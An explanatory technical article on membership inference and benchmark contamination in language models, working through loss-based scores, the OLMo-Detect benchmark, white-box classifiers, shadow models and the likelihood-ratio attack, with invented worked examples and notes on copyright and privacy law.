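# Contamination Tests and Membership Inference: Detecting Whether a Language Model Was Trained on Particular Documents

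## What it means to ask whether a model saw a document

Membership inference is the task of deciding, from a trained model, whether its developer trained it on a particular text. The tester already has this text, called the candidate document, which is a member if it was in the training data and a non-member otherwise. Contamination is the case where a benchmark's test questions, or close variants of them, are in the training data. It worries people who measure AI systems because a high score may then reflect memory of the answers.

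The question arises because developers of most leading models do not publish what they trained on. Finlayson (2026), in *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models*, sorts models by what is public. A fully open model such as OLMo or Pythia comes with its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its data and its code. An open-weight model such as Llama comes with the weights alone. Users of a closed model such as Claude or Gemini can only send text and receive text. Anyone can search a fully open model's training data for a document, but for the other two kinds an outsider has to infer from the model itself whether the document was included. Researchers first tried this kind of inference on medical datasets, where a person's presence in the data can reveal something private, and later applied it to machine learning.

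### How a model scores a text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these next-token probabilities, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, set out. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so practitioners add logarithms instead. The sum is the log-likelihood of the text. Its negative, averaged over the tokens, is the loss:

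$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

Take the sentence "The kettle was cold", with invented probabilities.

| Token | Probability, given the tokens before it | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| kettle | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| was | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| cold | 0.02 | −3.91 |

The logarithms add up to −14.73, which corresponds to a probability of 4 in ten million. Dividing by the four tokens and removing the minus sign gives a loss of 3.68 nats per token (the nat is the unit for natural logarithms). Almost half of the total comes from "kettle", which is hard to guess after "The" whether or not the sentence was in the training data.

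During training, a program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average loss on that batch of text. A text used in training therefore tends to have a lower loss than it would have had otherwise, and most membership tests look for that difference.

The difference is small. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran an official 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. They used a coin flip to choose which document from each of 7,814 matched pairs went into the training stream. Among the 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents where the chosen one was inserted once, exposure raised the log-likelihood by an average of 0.0221 nats per token, beyond any change in the document left out.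 A shift of that size would raise the probability of the kettle sentence from 4.0 in ten million to about 4.4 in ten million.

A good model also gives low loss to text it never trained on, because training is meant to help it predict new text. A newly written weather forecast may be easy to predict from a thousand old ones, while a document full of serial numbers stays hard to predict even after training on it. Finlayson calls this the hard problem of membership inference, since a tester who finds a low loss cannot tell memorisation from generalisation. In the OLMo experiment, Banaei and colleagues left some papers from arXiv, the preprint server, out of the training data. The model's predictions of these papers still improved by 0.0421 nats per token, presumably because it had trained on so many other arXiv papers. Inserting a paper in the training data added only a further 0.0232.

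### Stages of training

A document described as "in the training data" could have been used at any of several quite different stages of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical sequence. Pre-training trains the model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly web pages, academic papers and code. Mid-training continues on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, coding and question answering, and a further stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens accustoms the model to long documents. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a reward reinforces the successful attempts.

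A claim that a model saw a document should name the training stage at which it did. A news article most likely entered in pre-training, as a tiny fraction of trillions of tokens. Benchmark questions can also appear in mid-training data, which is much smaller and more concentrated. Ettinger and colleagues raise this problem about open-weight models whose developers keep that data private. In reinforcement learning, a test question can serve as a prompt and shape the model's behaviour without training directly lowering the loss on the question's own text, so a loss-based test could easily miss it.

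Researchers also have to decide how much of a document must appear in the training data for it to count as seen. Web text circulates in quotations, reposts and edited versions, so parts of a document may be in the training data even if the original file is not. Researchers set the rule by convention. In *OLMo-Detect*, a benchmark for membership tests, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) accept a text as a non-member only if fewer than 20% of its 13-grams (runs of 13 consecutive tokens) occur anywhere in the training data. An earlier benchmark set the limit at 80%. Banaei and colleagues excluded any supposedly unseen document that shared a passage of 40 words or more with the training data. An article that other sites had quoted at length could count as a non-member under one of these rules and be excluded under another.

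### What the tester can reach

Computing the loss in the kettle example requires the model's token probabilities, which many testers cannot get. With black-box access, a tester can only send prompts and read the generated text. Grey-box access, which Shi and colleagues assume, adds the token probabilities. White-box access adds the weights and internal activations, which are available to anyone who downloads an open-weight model.

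Other fields use these terms differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), written for incident investigators, uses "grey-box" only for the access of a company that deploys someone else's model and holds its own logs, system prompts and records of tool use. Under its definition of white-box access, an investigator also has the training data and could settle most membership questions with a text search. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) pairs each level of model access with an amount of information from the developer, from minimal to comprehensive. When a report mentions grey-box access, it is worth checking which definition it uses.

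*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a survey of third-party assessment as of December 2025, found that most evaluators had only black-box access through a programming interface. Some interfaces return token probabilities. Where they don't, outsiders can't run the most studied tests on the models that people most want to test.

### Why a good average is not enough

A membership test gives each candidate document a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way to measure how often the verdict is right. A fair coin flip decides whether to draw a document from the training data or from a set of non-members, and the test then scores that document. This is repeated many times. The procedure is fair only if both sets come from the same distribution. If every member but almost no non-member opened with the same stock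 phrase, a program could get a near-perfect result by looking for the phrase, without using the model.

The OLMo experiment provides realistic but optimistic error rates, because Banaei and colleagues could compare their model with a second model trained on the same data without the inserted documents, which no real tester has. With a single threshold for all types of document, their main score identified 3.8% of members and wrongly flagged 1% of non-members. For 100,000 candidates of which 5% are members, those rates would give the following results.

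| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 190 | 4,810 | 5,000 |
| Non-members | 950 | 94,050 | 95,000 |
| All | 1,140 | 98,860 | 100,000 |

The true-positive rate is the share of members that the test flags, 190 out of 5,000. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags, 950 out of 95,000. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 190 out of 1,140, or 17%. Unlike the two rates, precision depends on how common members are among the candidates. Precision would be 79% if half the candidates were members, and below 1% if only 0.2% were.

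The arithmetic behind this is short:

$$\text{odds of membership after a flag} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{true-positive rate}}{\text{false-positive rate}}$$

In the table, a flag multiplies the odds by 3.8. If the test caught every member at the same false-positive rate of 1%, a flag would multiply the odds by 100. But if only one candidate in 500 were a member, five out of six flags would still be wrong. Making flags more reliable than that requires lowering the false-positive rate to one in a thousand or one in ten thousand while still catching members.

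Papers often summarise a test with a different number, the AUC, which is the area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The score in the table has an AUC of 0.767. This sounds respectable even though most of the test's flags are false, because the AUC averages over every threshold, including those that would flag half of all non-members.

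Carlini, Chien and colleagues argued against such averages in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021). They compare two hypothetical attacks. The first identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, while the second is right 50.05% of the time about each person. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first is a serious breach of privacy and the second is worthless. They also tested the plain loss score on an image classifier, where it was right 60% of the time overall. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the score ranks as the most likely members, it was right only 48% of the time.

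A test's false-positive rate matters most when an accusation concerns a single document. The accuser has one result and no others to average it with, so its weight depends on how often the test would flag similar documents that the developer never used. The result is even weaker evidence if the accuser chose the document because the test flagged it. A publisher that runs a test with a 1% false-positive rate on 20,000 articles should expect about 200 flags even if the developer used none of them, and its lawyers would choose which articles to complain about from those 200.

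### Who asks, and what they need to know

The term "membership inference" is used for three questions: whether a developer trained on a particular document, whether it trained on a particular collection, and what it trained on. These questions require different evidence, and the people who ask them can tolerate different kinds of error.

Benchmark makers mostly ask whether a model saw a collection of test questions, which are often on the public web. They want to know whether the model's score overstates what it can do. A strong suspicion is often enough for them, since discarding a few questions the model never saw does little harm.

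Rights holders may ask about one novel or a whole archive, and the outcome can depend on who has the burden of proof. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Szpunar advised the EU's Court of Justice on a press publisher's case against Google (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He concluded that nothing supported the assumption that the publisher's articles had been used to train the Gemini models, and that the questions about training were therefore hypothetical and inadmissible. A French bill would shift the burden to developers. Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* reports that a court would presume a developer had used a work once some indication made this plausible, and the developer would have to prove otherwise. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in April 2026, but the National Assembly ran out of time to debate it on 19 November. Arthur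 Mensch, who heads the French developer Mistral, objects that a company would have to expose its trade secrets to prove that it had not used a work. Under such a law, a weak membership test might be enough to start a case, and a developer facing a false positive would have to disprove it.

Privacy regulators want assurance, for every individual, that nobody can infer that person's presence in the training data. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) examines the draft anonymisation guidelines that the European Data Protection Board published in July 2026, and points out that a failed attack may only mean that the attack was weak. In the paper's example, a test wrongly flags one record in a thousand. Run on 1,000 training records, it should produce about one flag even if the model leaks nothing, so a few real leaks would not stand out. An average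 over many records is even weaker evidence about the one person who asks for erasure.

Auditors of developers' claims have the hardest task. California's training-data law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to disclose their sources and whether these include copyrighted or personal material, and the EU has its own disclosure template, according to PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use*. The European Parliament called for much more detailed disclosure in its resolution of 10 March 2026, including lists of every copyrighted work used, according to Mondaq's *Navigating Copyright In The Age Of Generative AI*. An auditor can test each item on such a list, but would be more interested in what the developer left off it.

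Detecting training on a collection is much easier than detecting training on a single document. In the OLMo experiment, the test caught only 3.8% of individual members, but 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, because shifts too small to detect reliably in one document add up across many. That figure assumes the near-perfect twin and well-matched non-members. Adding more documents does not help an auditor find out what the developer trained on, because the loss can only be computed for a given text, and an auditor looking for an omission has no text to test.

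## Scoring a document with the model's own probabilities

A tester who has a document and can read the model's token probabilities can compute the model's loss on it in seconds. To judge whether that loss is suspiciously low, the tester needs to compare it with the loss the model would have had if the developer had left the document out of the training data. Only the developer could measure that second loss, by training the model again. An outsider can approximate it with a reference model that never saw the document, if a suitable one exists. The scores below use only the model under test, and each relies on a crude guess at the second loss.

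### Loss and Min-K% on a ten-token text

The simplest score is the uncorrected loss. Many papers instead use perplexity, which is *e* to the power of the loss and so ranks documents in the same order.

The sentence "The ferry to Inverkell leaves at dawn on market days" serves as an example. The place and the probabilities are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Token | Probability | Natural logarithm |
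|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| ferry | 0.0005 | −7.60 |
| to | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| Inverkell | 0.0001 | −9.21 |
| leaves | 0.15 | −1.90 |
| at | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| dawn | 0.02 | −3.91 |
| on | 0.08 | −2.53 |
| market | 0.004 | −5.52 |
| days | 0.40 | −0.92 |

The logarithms add up to −36.70, so the loss is 3.67. Min-K% ignores the easy tokens and averages only the K% with the lowest probabilities, a set written here as $S_K$:

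$$\text{Min-K\%}(x)=\frac{1}{|S_K|}\sum_{i\in S_K}\log P(w_i\mid w_{<i})$$

With K at 20, the set contains "Inverkell" and "ferry", and the score is −8.41. A score closer to zero suggests that the text was in the training data. The idea is that an unseen text usually contains a few tokens to which the model assigns very low probability, and that training on the text raises those probabilities.

Suppose training on this sentence made "Inverkell" five times as likely, at 0.0005. The loss would fall by 0.16, to 3.51. Min-K% would rise by 0.80, to −7.60, because it averages the change over two tokens instead of ten. Suppose also that the model never saw an otherwise identical sentence in which the ferry goes to Dublin, and that it gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.02 and every other token the same probability as before. That sentence has a loss of 3.14 and a Min-K% score of −6.56, so both scores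 rank it as more likely to be in the training data than the Inverkell sentence, even after training on the latter. The rare name affects both scores more than training does, and Min-K% magnifies both effects. The example also assumes a larger training effect than Banaei and colleagues measured, since their average shift was about a seventh of the 0.16 used here.

### Guessing how predictable the text is

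Several scores try to correct for text that is easy anyway. The crudest correction uses zlib, an ordinary file-compression program:

$$\text{zlib score}(x)=\frac{\text{loss}(x)}{\text{compressed size of } x \text{ in bytes}}$$

A low ratio of loss to zlib-compressed size suggests that the model was trained on the document. Repetitive text has a low loss, but it also compresses well, so the small compressed size offsets the low loss. However, zlib only finds strings that recur within the document. A new contract built from stock clauses, each used once, hardly compresses, while a model trained on thousands of contracts predicts it easily, so the score will tend to flag it wrongly. The score also depends on length, because the loss is an average per token while the compressed size grows with every line, so comparisons are only fair between documents of similar length.

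Min-K%++ takes its correction from the model. At each position the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the score standardises the actual token against all of them:

$$z_i=\frac{\log P(w_i\mid w_{<i})-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability. The final score averages the lowest K% of the $z_i$ values. A probability of 0.02 is relatively high where hundreds of words could plausibly come next, but low where the model gave 0.9 to another word. Training is supposed to push a member's tokens towards the peaks of the distribution, which should raise $z_i$.

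Training on a text does not always raise its standardised values, because training also changes the mean and the standard deviation. If only two tokens are possible and the one that appears in the text has a probability $p$ above one half, the formula reduces to $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. Raising $p$ from 0.6 to 0.99 then lowers the standardised value from 0.82 to 0.10, as if the text had become less familiar. Averaging only the lowest values reduces this effect, but the correction can still remove some of the signal it was meant to expose.

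Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, propose a gentler version. They subtract from each token's loss a multiple $\lambda$ of the entropy, which is the loss the model would expect on average at that position, and count each distinct token only where it first occurs. Their case for this rests on a short piece of algebra. Let $\Delta L$ be the difference in loss between a random non-member and a random member, and $\Delta H$ the difference in entropy. Then

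$$\text{Var}(\Delta L-\lambda\Delta H)=\text{Var}(\Delta L)-2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(\Delta L,\Delta H)+\lambda^2\,\text{Var}(\Delta H)$$

Hard texts tend to have high loss and high entropy, so the covariance is positive and a modest $\lambda$ reduces the noise. The average gap between members and non-members stays the same only if both groups have the same average entropy. If training also lowers the entropy of members, the subtraction removes signal as well as noise, and $\lambda$ has to balance the two. Ke and colleagues report an average AUC up to 3.5% better than existing scores. But their main comparison uses WikiMIA and a similar set of Stack Exchange posts, and in both the non-members are years newer than the members.

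The same paper derives a lower bound on the average loss gap. The bound is a term proportional to $1/N$, for $N$ training documents, minus a penalty for imperfect optimisation. With billions of documents, the first term is tiny and the penalty can easily exceed it, so the bound guarantees very little for a large language model.

### Altered copies and added prefixes

Another approach compares the document with altered copies of itself. A second model masks some of the words and fills the gaps with substitutes, and the score is the document's log-likelihood minus the average over the $m$ copies:

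$$\text{neighbour score}(x)=\log P(x)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log P(\tilde{x}_j)$$

The copies share the original's topic and style, so a large difference should reflect familiarity with the exact wording. But poor substitutes can also produce a difference. "On market days" is a better phrase than "on market weeks", so a model will assign it a higher probability even if it wasn't trained on the sentence. The method also requires running the model once for every copy.

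ReCaLL, the best-known prefix method, changes what comes before the document. The tester puts some text known to be a non-member in front and computes a ratio:

$$\text{ReCaLL}(x)=\frac{\log P(x\mid \text{prefix})}{\log P(x)}$$

Both logarithms are negative, so a ratio above 1 means that the prefix made the document less likely. The original ReCaLL paper reports that an unrelated prefix worsens predictions of members more than predictions of non-members. Shi and colleagues found the reverse on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems with worked answers. ReCaLL's AUC there was 0.10, so it ranked a non-member above a member nine times out of ten. The problems all have the same rigid format, so a prefix made of other problems gave the model examples to imitate and improved its predictions of members. A tester could reverse the verdicts, but would need some known members to find out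 that this was necessary.

All these scores need token probabilities. Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, estimate a substitute from generated text alone. For each word in the document, they give the model the preceding text, sample the next word 100 times, and measure how close in meaning the samples are to the real word. They do this both with and without a non-member prefix. They tested the method on MIMIR, which takes its members from the training data of the open Pythia models and its non-members from held-out data. With a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the average AUC was 0.70, only slightly lower than the 0.74 reached by the plain loss, which uses the probabilities. However, a 500-word article would require about 100,000 samples. For commercial models, Yi and Li took only ten samples per word to save money.

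### OLMo-Detect

The scores are so sensitive to a text's difficulty that their measured accuracy depends heavily on how researchers choose the non-members. OLMo-Detect, which Shi and colleagues published in October 2026, is the most careful attempt so far to choose them well. It uses OLMo 2, whose training data is public, and covers nine types of data from pre-training, mid-training and post-training. For each type, it has about 217,000 tokens each of members and non-members, all from the same source.

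Shi and colleagues matched the two sets on quality, date and wording. OLMo 2's developers had kept only the web pages, code and forum answers that passed a quality threshold, so the rejected material is worse on average. The benchmark therefore takes non-members from just below the threshold and members from just above it. The web pages in the two sets have average quality scores of 0.01809 and 0.01811. They matched dates wherever the source recorded them, and the research papers in both sets date from mid-December 2022 on average. They measured the difference in wording with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets' token frequencies, which is 0 if both sets use every token equally often and 1 if they have no token in common. It ranged from 0.01 to 0.15. A search program achieved this by repeatedly swapping candidate members in and out, sometimes accepting a worse match to avoid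 getting stuck.

They also removed non-members that shared too many 13-grams with the training data. On average, 5.3% of a remaining non-member's 13-grams still occur in that data. No candidates from arXiv or from a collection of mathematical proofs and code passed this filter, so the benchmark excludes both. As a check, they tested whether a blind classifier that used only word counts could tell members from non-members, and its AUC was between 0.48 and 0.52 on every type of data.

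The filter may still make the task a little too easy. It applies only to non-members, so it removes documents full of widely copied passages from the non-members but leaves them among the members, and word counts would not reveal this. Results on MIMIR's Wikipedia articles show how much a filter can matter. Yi and Li use a version filtered on 7-grams and get an AUC of 0.66 for the loss. Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Breadcrumbs*, use a version with a much looser 13-gram limit and get 0.52 with nearly the same model. The strict filter may have removed non-members that were really copies of training text, or it may have selected unusual articles that any model would find hard. Either would raise the AUC, but only removing the copies would make it more accurate.

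Shi and colleagues ran 18 membership tests on four sizes of OLMo 2. Ten use token probabilities, including the loss, zlib, Min-K%, Min-K%++ and ReCaLL, and one uses altered copies. Two rely on prompts. One prompt names the dataset and has the model complete the document, and the other has the model pick the original from among four paraphrases. Two more tests measure how similar the model's repeated answers are. The last three are supervised, meaning they first learn from labelled members or non-members.

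The best average AUC was 0.68, reached by both Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest scores, and a supervised method that tracks how the loss changes along the text. The 15 unsupervised tests averaged 0.58, and the prompt-based ones did no better than guessing. The table compares these results with those of Yi and Li on two older benchmarks, WikiMIA (32-word texts) and MIMIR (the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia).

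| Score | WikiMIA | MIMIR (7-gram) | OLMo-Detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Zlib | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Min-K% | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Neighbours | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| ReCaLL | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.46 |

The two scores that do best on WikiMIA do worst on OLMo-Detect. They beat the plain loss on WikiMIA, where members and non-members differ in age, but this apparent advantage disappeared when researchers matched the two sets.

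Labelled examples helped little. The best supervised method's AUC was only 0.03 higher than that of its unsupervised version, and it fell from 0.68 to 0.61 when the method was trained only on the other eight types of data. The second setup is closer to an auditor's real position, since someone who already had labelled members of the right type would know much of the answer.

#### Mathematics, model size and shifted data

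The average of 0.68 combines very different results for different types of data. Among the tests with an overall AUC of at least 0.60, the average was 0.88 on the GSM8K problems used in mid-training and 0.90 on the GSM8K prompts used in reinforcement learning. It was 0.59 on everything except GSM8K and MATH, another set of purpose-built problems. Mathematics in general was no easier to detect, with averages of 0.57 on mathematical web pages and 0.61 on forum questions. The average on preference-tuning data was 0.50.

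Repetition does not explain the difference, because the web-page members occur nine times each in the training data and score 0.62, while the MATH prompts occur 1.5 times and score 0.74. Shi and colleagues do not establish the cause. One possibility is the roughly ten billion tokens of synthetic mathematics in OLMo 2's mid-training data. If some of it imitated GSM8K's training problems, the model had far more exposure to them than it got from exact copies alone. The 0.90 also does not prove that reinforcement learning leaves a strong trace in the loss, because the model had already trained on the same GSM8K problems during mid-training.

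The tests worked better on larger models, but the improvement slowed above 13 billion parameters. The average AUC of the more effective unsupervised tests rose from 0.61 at one billion parameters to 0.68 at 13 billion, then by only 0.01 more at 32 billion. Zlib still rose from 0.70 to 0.72 over that last step. The developers also trained the larger models for more passes through the pre-training data, making one pass for the two smaller models, 1.2 for the 13-billion model and 1.5 for the largest. The plateau is therefore weak evidence about how well the tests would work on much larger commercial models.

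To test the effect of poor matching, Shi and colleagues also built a shifted version. They kept the non-members and drew the members at random, without matching quality, date or wording. Every test's AUC changed significantly on at least three of the seven types of data they could use for this, and the largest change was 0.42. The direction was unpredictable. On mathematical web pages, the same shift raised the loss's AUC by 0.29 and lowered zlib's by 0.31. Poor matching can therefore greatly overstate or understate how well a test works, and a tester cannot correct for it without knowing which has happened.

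The results also hold for the few other models whose training data is open enough to check. On DCLM-Baseline and SmolLM2, two model families from other developers, the five best tests had AUCs within 0.04 of those on OLMo 2 models of similar size. Ordinary web text remained hard to classify, with AUCs of 0.51 to 0.64.

### Looking inside the model

White-box access gives a tester much more than token probabilities, and it seems natural that this should help. There is a theoretical argument that it should not. Brännvall and colleagues summarise it from a 2019 paper by Sablayrolles and colleagues, *White-box vs Black-box*. In its idealised picture, training picks a set of weights $\theta$ at random, and favours weights with a low total loss on the training data. Adding one document $x$ multiplies the chance of each set of weights by a factor that depends only on the loss $\ell_\theta(x)$ on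 that document. The evidence that $x$ was a member is then

$$\frac{P(\theta\mid x \text{ in})}{P(\theta\mid x \text{ out})}=\frac{e^{-\ell_\theta(x)/T}}{\text{average of } e^{-\ell_{\theta'}(x)/T} \text{ over models } \theta' \text{ trained without } x}$$

where $T$ sets how random the choice of weights is. The tested model appears only in the numerator, and only through its loss. Two models with the same loss on $x$ give the same evidence, however different their weights are. The denominator is the missing number from the start of this section: how well models that never saw the document predict it.

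The argument holds only approximately, because real training processes documents in a particular order and stops early. Even if it held exactly, it would only rule out a white-box method that beats the loss combined with a good value for the denominator. A white-box method could still beat the loss alone if the model's internal workings reveal how hard the document would have been to predict had the model not been trained on it.

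*AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) reports far better results than any on OLMo-Detect. It uses attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it processes each new one. Every layer has several attention heads, each with its own table of weights. The method measures how much these tables change from one layer to the next and when the tester drops or replaces tokens or adds a prefix. A small neural network then learns from labelled examples to separate members from non-members. On 32-word WikiMIA texts, the method reached AUCs of 0.98 to 1.00, and with LLaMA 13B one version identified 88% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%.

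Makhija and colleagues combine attention with hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They compute 2,085 features for a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, such as how far the hidden state moves between layers and how confident the predictions are. They then train a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) on these features. The average AUC was 0.85. Middle layers gave the strongest signal. On the loosely filtered Wikipedia articles, the method reached an AUC of 0.89 with that model, while the loss gave 0.50.

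That second result is harder to dismiss than the WikiMIA one, because MIMIR's members and non-members come from the same corpus. Makhija and colleagues also tested altered Wikipedia articles with about 15% of the words masked and replaced, and the classifier detected only 15% of the altered members. The alterations preserve the topic, so the classifier was evidently not relying on topic alone. But replaced words also make text less natural, so this does not prove that it was detecting membership. A direct check would be to run the method on OLMo-Detect, whose 18 tests include no white-box ones. There is some reason to expect a lower score there, because even with a near-perfect twin model to supply the denominator, Banaei and colleagues reached only 0.767 on documents inserted once into OLMo 2 1B's training data.

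In *G-Drift MIA*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) take a single training step that adjusts the model's weights to raise the loss on the candidate. They then record how the loss, the raw score of the correct token and the final hidden state change. A simple classifier using seven such measurements had AUCs between 0.90 and 1.00 on three sets of questions and answers, one of them made from WikiMIA.

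These figures are little evidence about pre-training. Ranjan and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on the members to make it memorise them, and some of their non-members were questions with wrong answers, which a model could reject using only knowledge of the right ones. The backward step also contributed little. Removing every measurement taken after it lowered the AUC for a small Llama model on the WikiMIA questions only from 0.960 to 0.950. The perplexity baseline was also oddly low, at 0.50 to 0.62 on those questions, since fine-tuning on the members should have lowered their loss a good deal.

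| Method | What it measures | Test data | Reported AUC | Loss or perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaree and colleagues | Attention | WikiMIA, 32 words | 0.98–1.00 | 0.64–0.70 |
| Zaree and colleagues | Attention under altered input | MIMIR, average of seven sources | 0.83–0.87 | 0.69–0.70 |
| Makhija and colleagues | Hidden states and attention | MIMIR, Wikipedia | 0.65–0.90 | 0.50–0.54 |
| Ranjan and colleagues | Reaction to a backward step | WikiMIA as questions, after fine-tuning | 0.96–1.00 | 0.50–0.62 |

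It is also unclear what the classifiers detect. Zaree and colleagues write in one passage that attention shifts more for members when the input changes, and in another that it shifts less. Ranjan and colleagues are also inconsistent about whether members drift more or less after the backward step. A trained classifier works in either case because it learns whichever difference separates the two labelled sets, including differences in date or style unrelated to training.

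All three methods also need documents labelled as members of the tested model's training set. For Pythia, a tester can take them from the public training data. For an open-weight model with secret training data, testers usually label old documents as members and recent ones as non-members. A classifier with thousands of features can then score well by learning to tell old text from new.

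## Comparing with a model that did not see the document

How well a model predicts a document depends far more on what the document contains than on whether the model trained on it. In the ferry example, replacing "Inverkell" with "Dublin" changed the loss by 0.53, while training changed it by only 0.16. A reference model that never trained on the candidate lets a tester measure the document's difficulty and subtract it. The simplest score of this kind, which Banaei and colleagues call the reference ratio, is the difference between the two models' average log-likelihoods:

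$$\text{reference ratio}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\left[\log P_{\text{target}}(x)-\log P_{\text{reference}}(x)\right]$$

Suppose the target (the model under test) was trained on the Inverkell sentence and has a loss of 3.51 on it, while the reference model, which was not, has a loss of 3.67. The score is the difference, 0.16. Neither model was trained on the Dublin sentence, and both have a loss of 3.14 on it, so its score is 0. The target's loss alone had wrongly ranked the Dublin sentence as more likely to be training data, because its loss is lower.

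Without a reference model, scores barely separate members from non-members that are equally difficult to predict. Banaei and colleagues compared documents that OLMo 2 1B had predicted equally well before it trained on one of them. The loss had an AUC of 0.519, zlib 0.517 and Min-K% 0.527, while the same scores reached 0.65 to 0.68 on OLMo-Detect. OLMo-Detect matches quality, date and wording but not difficulty, so some of its members may have been easier to predict even before training. It also includes documents that the model saw many times, which would raise the AUC through a real effect of training. Ke and colleagues' entropy correction, applied to every token with $\lambda$ set to 1, was the best score without a reference model, with an AUC of 0.566.

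### Shadow models

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced the idea of training substitute models to learn how a model's outputs differ between records it was trained on and records it wasn't. Its targets are classifiers, which assign a probability to each of a fixed set of classes. The attacker trains several "shadow models" on data similar to the target's, preferably with the same commercial service that built the target. Because the attacker chose the shadow models' training data, they can label each output "in" or "out" according to whether the record was in that data. They then train another classifier to tell the two kinds of output apart. Given the target's output on a candidate record, this classifier predicts whether the target was trained on that record.

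The attacker also needs data to train the shadow models. Shokri and colleagues tried drawing records from population statistics and using a noisy copy of the real training data. They also used the target model to generate records, starting from a random record and keeping the changes that raised the model's confidence in a chosen class.

Against models trained on 10,000 retail records, the attack had a median accuracy of 94% for Google's service and 74% for Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing. With entirely synthetic shadow data, its accuracy against Google's models was still 90%. These classifiers were trained on tiny datasets and fitted them closely, so they were much easier targets than a language model trained on trillions of tokens.

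The attack classifier learns a separate rule for each class, but it does not account for records that are unusually easy or hard within a class. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, it was right 60% of the time overall but identified only 0.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They also trained 1,024 classifiers on random subsets of the photographs and recorded the losses of individual images. Some images had a low loss even when they were left out of training. Others had a high loss when left out and a very low loss when included, so no single loss threshold works for both kinds.

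### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues therefore proposed the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which gives every candidate its own pair of distributions. They start from a theorem in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. It states that, at any fixed false-positive rate, the test that catches the most members compares how probable the observation is under each of the two hypotheses. The observation here is the target's score $s$ on the candidate:

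$$\Lambda=\frac{p(s\mid \text{trained with } x)}{p(s\mid \text{trained without } x)}$$

Nobody knows these two distributions, so the attacker estimates them.

1. Collect a pool of documents that includes the candidate, and train many reference models, each on a random half of the pool. About half of the models will have seen the candidate.
2. Compute the candidate's loss under every reference model.
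3. Fit one normal distribution to the losses from the models that saw the candidate and another to the losses from those that did not. This takes two means and two variances.
4. Compute the candidate's loss under the target, and divide its density under the "in" distribution by its density under the "out" distribution.
5. Flag the candidate if the ratio exceeds a threshold chosen to give the desired false-positive rate.

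For image classifiers, Carlini and colleagues first convert the model's confidence $p$ in the correct class to $\log(p/(1-p))$, because the losses are far from normally distributed. Later work on language models uses the loss directly.

The table applies steps 3 and 4 to two documents, with invented numbers.

| | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss, models trained with it | 2.90 | 2.45 |
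| Variance | 0.0016 | 0.0025 |
| Mean loss, models trained without it | 2.98 | 2.51 |
| Variance | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Loss under the target | 2.91 | 2.50 |
| Density under "in" | 9.67 | 4.84 |
| Density under "out" | 2.99 | 7.82 |
| Likelihood ratio | 3.2 | 0.62 |

A simple loss test would flag document B first because its loss is much lower. But models not trained on B also predict it well, and the target's loss on B is close to their average, which is mild evidence against membership. The target's loss on document A is typical of models trained on A and 1.4 standard deviations below the average for models that were not. The likelihood ratio of 3.2 is still weak evidence. If one candidate in twenty were a member, this ratio would raise the probability that A is a member from 5% to about 15%.

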